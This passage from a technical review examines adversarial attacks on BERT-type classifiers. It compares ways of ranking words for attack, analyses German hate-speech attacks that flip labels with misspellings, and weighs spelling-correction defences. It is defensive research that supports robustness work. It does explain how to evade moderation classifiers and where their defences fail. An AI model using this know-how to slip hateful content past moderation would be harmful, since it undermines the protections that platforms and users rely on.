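Hsieh and colleagues ran these attacks on Yelp reviews, which the models sort into positive and negative, and on an entailment task, in which the models classify one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither. They used 100 texts that every model had classified correctly. The LSTM in the table has a single attention layer.

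| Word replaced | LSTM, reviews | BERT, reviews | LSTM, entailment | BERT, entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word, one try | 1.1% | 0.8% | 17.8% | 9.2% |
| Lowest attention | 16% | 11% | 57% | 53% |
| Highest attention | 62% | 17% | 78% | 54% |
| Largest leave-one-out effect | 79% | 52% | 95% | 75% |

On BERT, the attention attack scored 17% and the random attack 0.8%, but most of that gap comes from the number of tries each was allowed. The random attack's score is an average over single tries, while the attention attacks could keep trying new words in the same place. The second and third rows are a fairer comparison because they differ only in which word is replaced. On BERT, replacing the word with the most attention instead of the least made the attack succeed on six more reviews out of 100 and one more entailment pair. On the LSTM, the increases were 46 and 21.

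The difference between the two models makes sense because the LSTM's only attention layer feeds almost directly into the label, whereas BERT's first layer has eleven more layers after it. Using attention from BERT's last layer worked even less well, with a success rate below 10% on the reviews. By that layer, each token's vector contains information from the whole text, so a high weight on a token doesn't necessarily mean the word at that position is important.

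On reviews classified by BERT, the black-box leave-one-out ranking succeeded three times as often as the best white-box attack based on attention, although it needs only the classifier's output. All the attacks replaced words crudely and could turn "a good restaurant" into "a bad restaurant". When people judged the reviews from the leave-one-out attack on BERT, only 64.6% of their answers matched the original label, so the success rates in the table are too high if an adversarial example has to keep its meaning.

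### Whether attention shows which words matter

Researchers were already arguing about whether attention weights explain a model's decisions. Many papers had presented them as explanations, but Jain and Wallace (2019) objected in *Attention is not Explanation* that the weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could lead to the same prediction.

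An attention layer multiplies each token's contribution by its weight, so a word with less attention can still affect the score more. Suppose "the" has a weight of 0.8 and would raise the "hateful" score by 0.1 before weighting, while "vermin" has a weight of 0.2 and would raise it by 3. Their weighted effects are 0.08 and 0.6, so "vermin" has a quarter of the attention but more than seven times the effect. If two words would raise the score by the same amount before weighting, moving weight from one to the other doesn't change the score.

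Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation, and they proposed four tests for recurrent networks such as the LSTM:

- Give every word the same weight. If the model does just as well, it did not need attention for the task and there is nothing to explain.
- Retrain the model from different random starting points, to see how much the weights vary anyway.
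- Freeze the weights from one trained model and use them in a simpler one, to see whether they carry useful information.
- Train a whole model to make the same predictions with different attention, instead of altering the weights one text at a time.

Wiegreffe and Pinter found models with misleading attention, but the attention weights from these models performed poorly when frozen and reused in another model. They concluded that "Attention is not Explanation" had not shown attention to be useless as an explanation.

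*Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) calls this argument unlikely to end soon, and *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists several studies that side with Jain and Wallace. An attacker can ignore most of it. Alternative weights that would give the same prediction are a problem for someone who wants the one true reason for a decision, but an attacker only needs to know which word will flip the label when changed, and can test that directly on the classifier.

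### Attention, gradients and leave-one-out compared

The closest recent comparison on BERT-type models concerns detecting attacks. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) describes a method that ranks the words of a text, masks the top 20 one at a time, and trains a detector to recognise attacked texts by how much each mask changes the model's representation. Tuck and Verma tested it on two successors to BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, using three datasets and three attacks. The table gives average detection accuracy, for which guessing would score 50%, over all 18 combinations and over the six that used the character-level attack DeepWordBug.

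| How the words were ranked | All attacks | Character-level attack |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 78% | 83% |
| Attention, combined across layers | 79% | 85% |
| Attention multiplied by its gradient | 85% | 89% |
| Gradient | 89% | 93% |

Attention was hardly better than random ranking. Its two-point lead on the character-level attack came entirely from one of the six combinations. Gradients were best at finding the altered words. In reviews with one to six altered words, the top 20 words by gradient included over 80% of the altered ones.

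These results favour gradients, but they don't establish that an attacker should use them, because Tuck and Verma computed the rankings on texts that an attack had already changed. A misspelled word may have a large gradient because of the misspelling, which would help a detector but wouldn't show that the original word was a good target.

In *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025), classifier explanations based only on attention were also notably weaker than those based on gradients or on changing the input.

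In a few sample sentences, the same paper also found only a weak and inconsistent link between attention weights and how pairs of words jointly affect the label.

Leave-one-out does best when the aim is to change an answer by deleting a word. *Reading Why* (2026) compared it with attention, gradients and combinations of the two on 1,000 pairs of inputs. Deleting the word that leave-one-out ranked first changed the answer almost as often as any single deletion could, within 0.3 percentage points. This is nearly true by definition, because leave-one-out tries every deletion before ranking them. A typo leaves part of the word in place, so the best word to delete may not be the best one to misspell.

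Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, compared attention and leave-one-out as ways of choosing which words to alter in emails sent to six filters, one of them based on DistilBERT. The two rankings did similar damage, but attention took less than a minute to compute, while leave-one-out took hours because it had to process every word in the whole collection of emails. A third ranking, which ran each word through a filter on its own and scored how much like spam it looked, did more damage than either.

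This result supports using attention on BERT less than it seems to, because Hotoğlu and colleagues took the attention weights from an LSTM with an attention layer and the leave-one-out scores from a plain LSTM. They then used the chosen words against all six filters. The experiment therefore shows how well word rankings from LSTMs transfer to DistilBERT, but it does not test how useful DistilBERT's own attention would be.

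Comparing complete attacks is even less informative. In *WADBERT* (2026), of five attacks against a BERT-based detector of malicious web requests, the one that ranks words by gradient had the highest success rate, but the attacks also differed in how they replaced the words. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) warn that a new attack may succeed more often either because it searches better or because its rules allow more changes.

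For a single post, the time attention saves hardly matters. Leave-one-out runs the classifier once on the original text and once for each word, so a 23-word post takes 24 runs. A gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass. The classifier's owner can use either method, but an outsider using leave-one-out may reach a query limit.

Khan and colleagues' attacks on German classifiers rank words by attention, so an attacker with the same access might succeed more often than these attacks did.

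## Word-level and character-level attacks on German BERT classifiers

Khan and colleagues built three attacks on German hate-speech classifiers. Each attack works through a post's words in order of attention. Two replace or insert whole words, and the third misspells words. The misspellings flipped 73.1% of labels on one dataset and 93.5% on the other, compared with 8.49% and 60.3% for the better word-level attack. Khan and colleagues conclude that models like BERT are more susceptible to character-level attacks. This holds for the attacks they ran, but their word-level attacks were weak by the standards of earlier work. They also did not measure whether ranking words by attention helped.

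### The classifiers and the software

Both classifiers are GBERT models that Khan and colleagues fine-tuned themselves.

| Dataset | Training posts | Validation posts | Test posts | Accuracy before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HASOC 2019 | 3,054 | 765 | 850 | 84% |
| GermEval 2021 | 2,594 | 650 | 944 | 69% |

They describe the two labels as hate speech and non-hate speech, but the positive class in both datasets is broader than that. In HASOC it also includes offensive and profane posts, as Wunderlin explains, and in GermEval it covers toxic comments in general. Some of the flipped labels may therefore belong to posts that contain a swear word but no hate speech.

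The attacks are available in BERT Probe, the Python package introduced earlier. In their paper on the software, Khan and colleagues say that they attack the test posts to measure robustness and the training posts to build the defences. Code Ocean, a service that hosts research code, certified the package as reproducible. But neither paper gives the perturbation budget behind the published results, so it is unclear how many edits the German experiments allowed.

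### The baseline: words suggested by a language model

The first attack adapts BAE, a black-box attack on English classifiers. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, let BERT itself suggest the new words. BERT learned to fill in blanked-out tokens during pretraining, so an attacker can blank out a word and collect suggestions that fit the sentence. BAE has four steps:

1. Rank the words by leave-one-out, deleting each one in turn.
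2. Blank out the top word, or add a blank beside it, and take BERT's 50 likeliest words for the blank.
3. Discard candidates that change the meaning of the sentence too much. When replacing a word, also discard candidates that are a different part of speech.
4. Run the classifier on each remaining candidate. If any of them flips the label, stop and keep the one closest in meaning to the original. If none does, keep the one that lowers the probability of the correct label the most and move on to the next word.

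Without step 3, BERT may well suggest "bad" for the last word of "the food was good", which fits the grammar perfectly.

A BERT classifier correctly labelled the film review "This film offers many delights and surprises" in the test data as positive. With step 3 in place, BAE changed the review to "This beautiful movie offers many pleasant delights and surprises". The classifier then labelled it negative, although the added words make it more positive.

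For their baseline, Khan and colleagues ranked the words by attention instead of by deletion and left out the checks in step 3. They meant it to improve on the attention attack of Hsieh and colleagues, which filled the chosen position with random words. The baseline's suggestions come from a language model and are certainly more fluent.

It isn't entirely clear how often the baseline inserts words rather than replacing them. The German study emphasises insertion to the left or right of the target word, while the software paper mentions only replacement. The choice could greatly affect the success rate. On seven English tasks, Garg and Ramakrishnan's accuracy figures for BERT imply success rates of 20% to 67% for replacement alone, and 40% to 87% when the attack replaced a word and then inserted another next to it.

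### The constrained attack

The second attack adds the two checks described earlier to the baseline, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.9363 and a matching part of speech.

Khan and colleagues present the part-of-speech and similarity checks as additions to a scheme borrowed from BAE, but BAE already had both kinds of check. The constrained attack is therefore close to BAE with a different ranking, and the baseline is BAE without the checks. The software paper mentions only the part-of-speech rule for this attack, so anyone repeating the experiment should confirm that the similarity condition is switched on.

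The part-of-speech rule makes sense for replacements, since a noun can usually stand where another noun stood. It makes much less sense for insertions, which add the new word next to the target word. Putting a second noun directly beside "Moderator", for example, would usually produce bad German. Garg and Ramakrishnan apply the rule only to replacements, and Khan and colleagues don't say whether they do the same.

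The similarity condition is weak against insertions. An insertion keeps every original word in order, so the similarity score stays high even if the new word changes the meaning. When Garg and Ramakrishnan asked people to judge the sentiment of reviews, they answered correctly for 90% to 96% of the original texts, 84% to 85% after replacements, and 79% to 84% after replacements with insertions. Yet the similarity scores were higher for the attack with insertions. Inserting "nicht" ("not") into a German sentence would also leave the other words in place but change the message.

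Khan and colleagues did not ask people to judge any of their altered posts, so the share of successful word-level attacks that kept the original meaning is unknown.

### Where the threshold of 0.9363 comes from

Khan and colleagues credit their four-decimal threshold to *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced TextFooler, a word-level attack that replaces words with near-synonyms. Khan and colleagues also say that BAE used the same value, but Garg and Ramakrishnan, who introduced BAE, give their threshold as 0.8.

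The number 0.9363 appears in TextAttack, an open-source library of attacks that BERT Probe depends on. According to a comment in the library's version of BAE, TextAttack's developers arrived at this number by correcting for a mistake that BAE had inherited from the TextFooler code.

The mistake concerns the angle between two sentence vectors. Let $\theta$ be that angle in radians. Angular similarity is

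$$\text{sim}(u, v) = 1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}, \qquad \theta = \arccos\big(\cos(u, v)\big)$$

so vectors that point the same way score 1 and vectors that point in opposite directions score 0. The TextFooler code left out the division by $\pi$ and calculated $1 - \theta$. A threshold of 0.8 in that code therefore requires $\theta \leq 0.2$. To get the same strictness from the correct formula, the threshold has to be

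$$1 - \frac{0.2}{\pi} = 0.9363$$

TextAttack takes TextFooler's original threshold to be 0.5 and converts it to $1 - 0.5/\pi = 0.8408$. The value 0.9363 is TextAttack's conversion of BAE's threshold, so crediting it to Jin and colleagues is a mistake.

There is a second problem. The conversion is correct for angular similarity, and TextAttack's recipe for TextFooler does use that measure. Its recipe for BAE sets the measure to cosine similarity instead, and Khan and colleagues also say they use the cosine. The same number then allows a much larger angle:

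| Threshold and measure | Largest angle allowed |
|---|---|
| 0.8, cosine similarity (as in the BAE paper) | 36.9° |
| 0.8, TextFooler code without the division by π | 11.5° |
| 0.9363, angular similarity | 11.5° |
| 0.9363, cosine similarity (as in the German study) | 20.6° |

A cosine threshold would have to be 0.980 to match the original code. The German attack's check is looser than the one in BAE's code but stricter than the one in BAE's paper. The OpenAttack library copied TextAttack's explanation and its threshold, rounded to 0.936.

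Implementations also differ in which text they compare. According to an email from BAE's author, quoted by TextAttack's developers, BAE's original code compares only the 15 words around each change and almost always accepts changes to texts of fewer than 15 words. It also compares each version with the previous one, so several small changes can add up to a large one. This probably explains why Amazon reviews altered by BAE's replacement attack had an average similarity of only 0.772 to the originals, below the supposed minimum of 0.8. TextAttack compares each version with the original text instead but keeps the 15-word window. Khan and colleagues compare whole posts with the original, so one changed word usually matters less in a longer post.

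They also don't name the model that turns German posts into vectors. Garg and Ramakrishnan used Google's Universal Sentence Encoder on English text, and another encoder could give quite different scores for the same pair of sentences. This doesn't invalidate the constrained attack, but the similarity threshold of 0.9363 was not chosen to mark where German readers stop seeing the same message.

### The character-level attack

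Khan and colleagues took the edits for their third attack from *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019), which is mainly about a defence. The attack can swap two neighbouring letters, drop a letter, add one, or replace one with a letter from a neighbouring key.

Pruthi and colleagues try every permitted edit until one flips the label. If none does, they keep the edit that lowered the classifier's confidence the most and search for a second one. To keep the text readable, they leave the first and last letters of each word alone and skip stopwords (very common words such as "the") and words of fewer than four letters. Khan and colleagues instead start from the word with the highest attention and look for the edits that change the classifier's confidence most.

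The German study doesn't list the restrictions on its attack, but it prints four altered posts, two from each dataset, and these show which of the original restrictions the attack followed. The counts below exclude web links.

| Dataset | Words in post | Words with four or more letters | Words altered | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HASOC 2019 | 23 | 13 | 10 | moderator → moserator, umfrage → umfraye |
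| HASOC 2019 | 24 | 15 | 6 | aber → ager, wählerwillen → wählersillen |
| GermEval 2021 | 13 | 7 | 2 | mehr → mwhr, reicht → recht |
| GermEval 2021 | 22 | 9 | 4 | inder → idner, oder → ofer |

Every altered word has at least four letters, contains a single edit, and keeps its first and last letters. The attack no longer follows the rule against altering stopwords. It misspelled "aber" ("but"), "oder" ("or") and, three times, "nicht" ("not"), which a German stopword list would normally include. Perhaps the software kept an English list or had none. The limit of one or two edits per text no longer applies either.

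Some of the typos follow the English keyboard layout. The attack replaced an "s" with a "z" in "muszte" for "musste", and a "g" with a "y" in "umfraye" for "umfrage". Those keys are neighbours on an English keyboard, but German keyboards swap Y and Z, so a German typist would rarely make either mistake. This hardly affects the success rates, but it makes the attack a slightly worse model of ordinary typing errors.

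The change from "reicht" ("is enough") to "recht" ("right") produced another German word. A reader can probably still guess the meaning from the rest of the sentence, but a defence that checks for unknown words will not detect the change.

### Success rates

The table gives the published success rates and the accuracy that would remain after the attacks if Khan and colleagues counted only posts that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack.

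| Attack | HASOC: success rate | HASOC: accuracy left | GermEval: success rate | GermEval: accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline word-level | 8.49% | 77% | 60.3% | 27% |
| Constrained word-level | 4.03% | 81% | 49.8% | 35% |
| Character-level | 73.1% | 23% | 93.5% | 4% |

The GermEval classifier labelled about 69% of the 944 test posts correctly, so an attack could change the label from correct to wrong on at most about 69% of all posts. The highest rate in the table is above that. Khan and colleagues must therefore have divided by the number of correctly labelled posts, which is the usual method, or counted every flipped label, including those that the attack happened to correct. The accuracy columns are valid only if the study divided by the correctly labelled posts.

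On the same assumption, the HASOC classifier labelled about 714 test posts correctly. The baseline flipped about 61 of them, the constrained attack about 29, and the character-level attack about 522. The two conditions on meaning and grammar reduced the word-level attack's successes by half on HASOC but by only about a sixth on GermEval.

All three attacks did better on GermEval, where the classifier was weaker to begin with. The possible reasons matter more for comparing the defences.

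### Queries, length and confidence

Khan and colleagues also compared how many classifier queries a successful attack needed. Both word-level attacks needed more queries on longer posts, while the character-level attack depended much less on length. This fits how the attacks search, since a word-level attack may test dozens of candidates for each word before moving to the next, and longer posts have more words. Length matters less for an attack that usually succeeds early, because it never reaches most of the words.

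The number of queries also grows with text length in English. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, TextFooler needed an average of 166 queries to attack BERT on film reviews of about 20 words and 1,134 on reviews of about 215 words.

When it succeeded, the character-level attack also changed the classifier's confidence more than the other attacks did. This is probably partly because it succeeded more often. An attack has to lower the classifier's confidence by just over 5 points to flip a label given with 55% confidence, but by more than 45 points to flip one given with 95%. The word-level attacks flipped only a few HASOC posts, presumably those the classifier was least sure about. The character-level attack flipped most of the test set, including posts with confident labels, so its average change in confidence had to be larger.

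Khan and colleagues also say that the character-level attack changes the text the least, but that depends on whether one counts characters or words. In the "moserator" post, the attack changed only 9% of the letters and digits but 43% of the words. OpenAttack's version of BAE stops after altering roughly a fifth of the words, so the changes to this post would have exceeded its limit.

### Whether misspellings really do more damage

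The comparison was arguably unequal. The constrained word-level attack had to preserve meaning and grammar, which reduces the number of solutions it can find, and Khan and colleagues state no such condition for the character-level attack.

Much of this objection fails because the baseline had neither condition and still trailed the character-level attack by 65 percentage points on HASOC and 33 on GermEval. The conditions accounted for only 4 and 11 points respectively, so something else must explain most of the gap.

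One possible explanation is that character-level attacks have more options. BAE considers 50 words for each position, whereas adding a single letter inside "moderator" gives about 200 misspellings, before counting swaps, drops and replaced letters. Pruthi and colleagues found that this variety matters. Contrary to their expectation, a model that reads word pieces was more vulnerable to typos than one that reads whole words. A model with a fixed list of words turns most typos into the same "unknown" token, so the attacker gets one alternative per word. BERT's tokenizer produces a different input for nearly every typo, and the attacker can choose the most damaging one. If this is the main reason, the weakness is a real property of BERT-type models and the study's conclusion is right.

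Another candidate is that the German word-level attacks were simply poor. Earlier attacks on English BERT classifiers did much better, as these success rates calculated from the published accuracies show:

| Word-level attack | Words ranked by | Tasks | Success rate against BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (Jin and colleagues) | Deletion | Five English | 80% to 93% |
| BAE, replacement only | Deletion | Seven English | 20% to 67% |
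| BAE, replacement and insertion | Deletion | Seven English | 40% to 87% |
| German baseline | Attention | HASOC, GermEval | 8%, 60% |
| German constrained attack | Attention | HASOC, GermEval | 4%, 50% |

The GermEval results fall within the range for BAE, but the HASOC results are lower than all others in the table, including those of the baseline that had no limits on meaning.

The task itself could be responsible. BAE did worst when the classifier had to separate subjective sentences from objective ones, and labels of that kind may depend on so many words that changing a few has little effect. The source of the suggested words could also matter. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that words proposed by BERT are less disruptive to a classifier built from the same BERT, which would explain why TextFooler sometimes beat BAE's replacement attack. Khan and colleagues don't say which German model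 generated their suggestions, but GBERT would have been the natural choice. The attention ranking could also have selected the wrong words to attack.

Success rates for word-level attacks also depend heavily on how strict the similarity check is. Both English papers ran TextFooler against BERT on the same collection of film reviews, starting from almost the same accuracy. The success rate is 87% from Jin and colleagues' figures and 64% from Garg and Ramakrishnan's. The main known difference is the similarity threshold, which according to TextAttack was 0.5 in the first paper and 0.8 in the second. This 23-point gap is a good reason not to treat the German percentages as fixed properties of word-level attacks.

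Studies in English support the conclusion better. Pruthi and colleagues allowed one misspelling per film review, and the accuracy of their BERT classifier fell from 90.3% to 45.8%, an attack success rate of 49%. BAE, which could replace as many words as necessary, achieved 48% on a similar collection of film reviews. TextFooler reached 87% on those reviews but altered about three words in each. The comparison is rough because the datasets and classifiers differ, but it supports a narrower claim than Khan and colleagues make, and supports it better: it suggests that a misspelling does more damage per altered word than a synonym does.

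### How much the attention ranking adds

The only white-box part of these attacks is the use of attention to rank words. After ranking, they test candidates against the classifier's output, exactly as a black-box attack does. Khan and colleagues argue that attention-guided attacks need a smaller perturbation budget. Showing this would require running the same attacks with the words in random order, or ranked by leave-one-out, and comparing the results at the same number of edits, but they report neither comparison.

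The four printed posts give some reason to doubt that ranking the words matters much. The attack altered 22 of the 44 words that had four or more letters, including ten of 13 in the "moserator" post. When an attack misspells three quarters of the eligible words, it makes little difference which one it starts with. Khan and colleagues chose these posts to illustrate a defence, so other successful attacks may have needed fewer edits, and ranking would matter more in those cases.

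Ranking words by attention saves some queries, but not many. TextFooler's averages against BERT imply that ranking by deletion (leave-one-out), at about one query per word, uses 12% to 20% of its queries, and testing replacements uses the rest. An attacker who can see only the classifier's probabilities could therefore run a very similar attack with slightly more queries. This attack might even work better, given how leave-one-out compared with attention on English BERT.

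The closest comparison from other work in German is Wunderlin's typo attack, which changed 28% of HateMonitors' labels across three datasets, compared with 73.1% for the character-level attack on HASOC. The character-level attack could choose among many misspellings and test each one against the classifier, while Wunderlin's made one random change per word without checking its effect. That advantage alone could explain the difference, even if attention contributed nothing.

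## Explicit defences: correcting the spelling before classification

Khan and colleagues' explicit defence corrects a post's spelling before classification. The corrected post still gets a label, whereas their other defence, the abstaining classifier, leaves a moderator with no label for a misspelled post.

### Replacing unknown words with their nearest neighbour

Khan and colleagues assume that every word in an incoming post should occur in the training posts. The corrector treats any other word as a possible misspelling and replaces it with the known word with the most similar spelling.

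To measure similarity, Khan and colleagues adapted Sentence-BERT, a network that gives similar sentences similar vectors. They fed it the characters of single words instead of whole sentences. They took training pairs from the Birkbeck spelling error corpus, a collection of English misspellings and the intended words. They labelled each pair using its Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of inserted, deleted or replaced characters that turns one word into the other. For example, "moserator" and "moderator" have a distance of 1.

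The defence then has four steps:

1. Compute a vector for every word in the training posts. This only has to happen once.
2. Split the incoming post into words and compute a vector for each.
3. Compare each word's vector with all the vocabulary vectors and find the highest cosine similarity.
4. If that similarity is at least 0.7 but below 1.0, replace the word with the vocabulary word that achieved it. Otherwise leave the word alone.

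A similarity of 1.0 means the word is already in the vocabulary. Below 0.7, no known word is close enough to be a plausible correction.

Khan and colleagues don't publish any similarity scores, so the ones below for "moserator" are invented:

| Vocabulary word | Similarity to "moserator" |
|---|---|
| moderator | 0.94 |
| operator | 0.74 |
| umfrage | 0.12 |

The highest score is between 0.7 and 1.0, so the defence changes "moserator" back to "moderator", and the tokenizer receives the original word. If no training post contained "moderator", the defence would change "moserator" to "operator".

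Khan and colleagues' paper on BERT Probe describes this defence but does not mention the threshold of 0.7. Without the threshold, the defence replaces every unknown word, including names that resemble nothing in the vocabulary.

It is also unclear whether the defence needs a neural network. A program could directly compute the Levenshtein distance between the unknown word and each vocabulary word, with no training and no risk of misjudging how many letters differ. Comparing vectors is probably faster with a large vocabulary, but Khan and colleagues don't compare the two methods.

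### Where the nearest word is the wrong word

This defence will almost certainly miss the change from "reicht" to "recht" in one of the GermEval posts. "Recht" ("right") is so common that the training posts very likely include it. Its similarity to itself is 1.0, so the defence leaves it unchanged. Only the rest of the sentence shows that the word is wrong, but the defence checks each word separately.

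The training posts come from social media, so they contain typos of their own. If a single post contains "nciht" for "nicht", the defence treats "nciht" as a known word.

The defence can also make the opposite mistake and replace a correct word because no training post contains it. This is a particular problem in German, where writers can freely join nouns into new compounds. One of the printed HASOC posts includes "wählerwillen" ("the will of the voters") and "verliererkoalitionen" ("coalitions of losers"), and the 3,054 training posts may well contain neither. In that case, the defence cannot restore "wählerwillen" after the attack has misspelled it. It might also change "verliererkoalitionen", which the attack left alone, to "koalitionen", deleting the disparaging half of the word.

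Ordinary English spellcheckers also change words that are already spelled correctly. *BERT-Defense* (Keller, Mackensen and Eger, 2021) describes one that was given a news sentence with several typos and changed the correctly spelled "airstrikes" to "airstrips".

Khan and colleagues suggest using all German words instead of the training vocabulary. This would protect ordinary words that are missing from the training posts, but no list can include every possible compound. A longer list also contains more words like "recht", which a typo can produce.

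Training the network on English misspellings probably does less harm than it seems to, since replacing one letter is much the same change in any language. However, English words don't contain "ß" and rarely contain umlauts, so the training data had few examples of either. Khan and colleagues don't report how many of the misspelled German words the network restored correctly.

### Whether the repair brings the text closer to the original

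They do report how much the corrected posts resemble the originals, using Jaccard similarity. For two sets $A$ and $B$, this is the number of items they share divided by the number of different items in both together:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The study doesn't specify what the sets contain, but words are the natural choice. The post with "reicht" has 11 different words, and the attack misspelled two of them, "mehr" ("more") and "reicht". The last row of the table covers a hypothetical case in which the defence wrongly shortens the compound "denkleistung" ("mental performance") to "leistung" ("performance").

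| Version of the post | Words shared with the original | Different words in total | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the attack | 9 | 13 | 0.69 |
| "mehr" restored | 10 | 12 | 0.83 |
| "mehr" restored, "denkleistung" replaced | 9 | 13 | 0.69 |

If a spelling corrector replaces more correct words than it repairs misspelled ones, the post ends up further from the original than it was after the attack.

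The defence brought the attacked posts closer to the originals on GermEval but moved them further away on HASOC. Khan and colleagues attribute the HASOC result to the large number of unknown words in the test posts. Web links may account for some of these words, since both printed HASOC posts end in shortened links, while the two from GermEval have none. The random characters in such links rarely recur, so the defence may replace one link with another. That would lower the Jaccard similarity without harming classification much.

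The defence still protected the HASOC classifier fairly well, cutting the attack's success rate to 9.5%, so a classifier evidently doesn't need the exact original text. Every replacement is a word from the training posts, so the classifier at least receives familiar tokens, and many different misspellings become the same word. An English study measured how much merging misspellings in this way matters.

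### A trained word recogniser

Pruthi and colleagues, whose typo attack Khan and colleagues adapted, proposed a corrector that takes the surrounding words into account. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and counts of the letters in between, ignoring their order. A recurrent neural network then reads the whole sentence in both directions and predicts the correct word at each position. Pruthi and colleagues trained it on film reviews whose words they had deliberately misspelled.

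The network ignores the order of a word's inner letters, so "moderator" and "moedrator" are the same input to it. "Moserator" differs from "moderator" only in having an inner "s" instead of a "d".

The network can predict only the 10,000 words in its vocabulary. For anything else it outputs "unknown", and Pruthi and colleagues tried three ways to deal with this:

- **Pass-through** leaves the word as it was, typo included.
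- **Background model** asks a second network, trained on a larger collection of film reviews with about 78,000 different words.
- **Neutral word** replaces the unknown word with "a", which says little about whether a review is positive or negative.

Pruthi and colleagues also tested After the Deadline, an open-source spellchecker. The table gives the accuracy of their BERT sentiment classifier with each corrector when the attacker may add zero, one or two typos per review. "Words wrong" is the share of words that the corrector got wrong after the team misspelled nearly every longer word.

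| Corrector | Words wrong | Sensitivity | No attack | One typo | Two typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| After the Deadline | 11.2% | – | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Pass-through | 10.2% | 30.3% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Background model | 6.9% | 14.7% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Neutral word | 10.6% | 11.3% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Sensitivity measures how many options the corrector leaves the attacker. Pruthi and colleagues took one word in a sentence, made all $n$ permitted misspellings of it, and counted the different texts that came out of the corrector:

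$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{number of different outputs}}{n}$$

A spelling corrector's sensitivity is the number of distinct outputs it produces divided by the number of misspellings it receives, averaged over many sentences. If it corrects 200 different misspellings of "beautiful" to "beautiful", the sensitivity is 1/200, or 0.5%. If it passes all 200 through unchanged, the sensitivity is 100%, and the attacker can try each one on the classifier.

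The background model restored the most words correctly, but the neutral word gave slightly better protection because it left the attacker fewer options. Correcting the spelling and protecting the label are therefore partly separate goals, which fits the HASOC result. This also counts against Khan and colleagues' suggestion of a longer word list, which may improve spelling correction without improving protection because it allows more possible outputs.

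Even without an attack, the neutral word lowered BERT's accuracy from 89.0% to 84.0% on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, because it replaced correctly spelled names with "a". Pass-through did not lower accuracy on the same test, and it still reached 81.5% under two typos, against 31.0% without a corrector. The neutral word could do more harm in hate-speech detection. A newly coined slur would be an unknown word, and replacing it with "a" would remove what the classifier should detect.

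Correcting the text worked much better than retraining the sentiment classifier on misspelled reviews. With one typo in a review, the retrained classifier reached only 47.0% accuracy, because it did not learn to handle typos in words that were never misspelled in its training data.

### Giving up on the original word

Pruthi and colleagues allowed one or two typos per review. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) allowed a typo in every word, as long as the first and last letters stayed the same. The four words "the movie was miserable" then have 431,842,320 possible versions. Against this attack, BERT with Pruthi and colleagues' corrector averaged 35.3% accuracy over six English tasks, down from 78.2%.

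Jones and colleagues' own defence, RobEn, groups words that are easy to confuse and replaces every word, misspelled or not, with the most common member of its group, rather than trying to recover the word the user meant. They then train BERT on text that has gone through the same replacement.

The typo "aet" could be "at" with an extra letter or "abet" with one missing, and a spellchecker may choose the wrong one. If "at" and "abet" are in the same group, the defence replaces both words and the typo with "at". BERT then receives the same input in all three cases, so the typo cannot change the label.

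Large groups make the classifier more robust, but they also remove information. If every word were in one group, no typo could have any effect, and BERT would learn nothing. Jones and colleagues balance two scores. Stability measures how few different replacements an attacker can cause:

$$\text{Stab} = -\sum_w \rho(w)\,|B(w)|$$

Here $\rho(w)$ is how often the word $w$ occurs in English, and $|B(w)|$ is the number of different replacements that $w$ and its typos can produce. Fidelity measures how much information the grouping keeps:

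$$\text{Fid} = -\sum_w \rho(w)\,\lVert v_w - \mu_w \rVert^2$$

Each word $w$ has a one-hot vector $v_w$, and $\mu_w$ is the frequency-weighted average of the vectors in the word's group. The algorithm starts with every word in its own group and merges groups as long as this improves $\gamma\,\text{Fid} + (1-\gamma)\,\text{Stab}$, with $\gamma = 0.3$.

Merging a rare word with a common one lowers the fidelity score less than merging two equally common words. If a group's two words make up all the text, in shares of 90% and 10%, the group's average vector is (0.9, 0.1) and the loss of fidelity is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.18. If the shares are equal, the loss is 0.5. BERT will treat the shared replacement mostly like the common word, so the merge harms only the few sentences that contain the rare word.

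The table gives average accuracy over the six tasks. "Simple grouping" joins all words linked by shared typos, directly or through a chain of any length, so the grouping is based only on stability.

| System | No attack | Under a search for harmful typos | Guaranteed for all permitted typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | – |
| BERT with Pruthi and colleagues' corrector | 78.2% | 35.3% | – |
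| RobEn, simple grouping | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| RobEn, balanced grouping | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The last column shows the main advantage of this defence. A search for adversarial typos may miss some that would fool the classifier, so it can overestimate accuracy. RobEn reduces the huge number of possible misspelled versions of a text to a handful of different inputs, so Jones and colleagues could test them all. For 66% of the film reviews, every permitted combination of typos led to the same input.

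However, RobEn lowers accuracy by 10 points on unattacked text. Based on the first two columns for BERT and the balanced grouping, RobEn labels more posts correctly overall only if attackers have altered more than about 13% of them. A platform where most people spell normally would do better with plain BERT, unless it cares much more about the attacked posts than the rest.

This drawback would probably be greater in German. Jones and colleagues grouped the 100,000 most frequent English words, and their method replaces any other word with a blank unless it is a permitted typo of a listed word. Many German compounds would be lost this way.

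### Look-alike letters, phonetic spellings and missing spaces

Keller and colleagues tested correctors on more than ordinary typos. They used Zéroe, a collection of ten kinds of altered spelling that people can usually still read. One kind replaces letters with similar-looking symbols, another spells words by sound ("dreyvinn" for "driving"), and another removes spaces.

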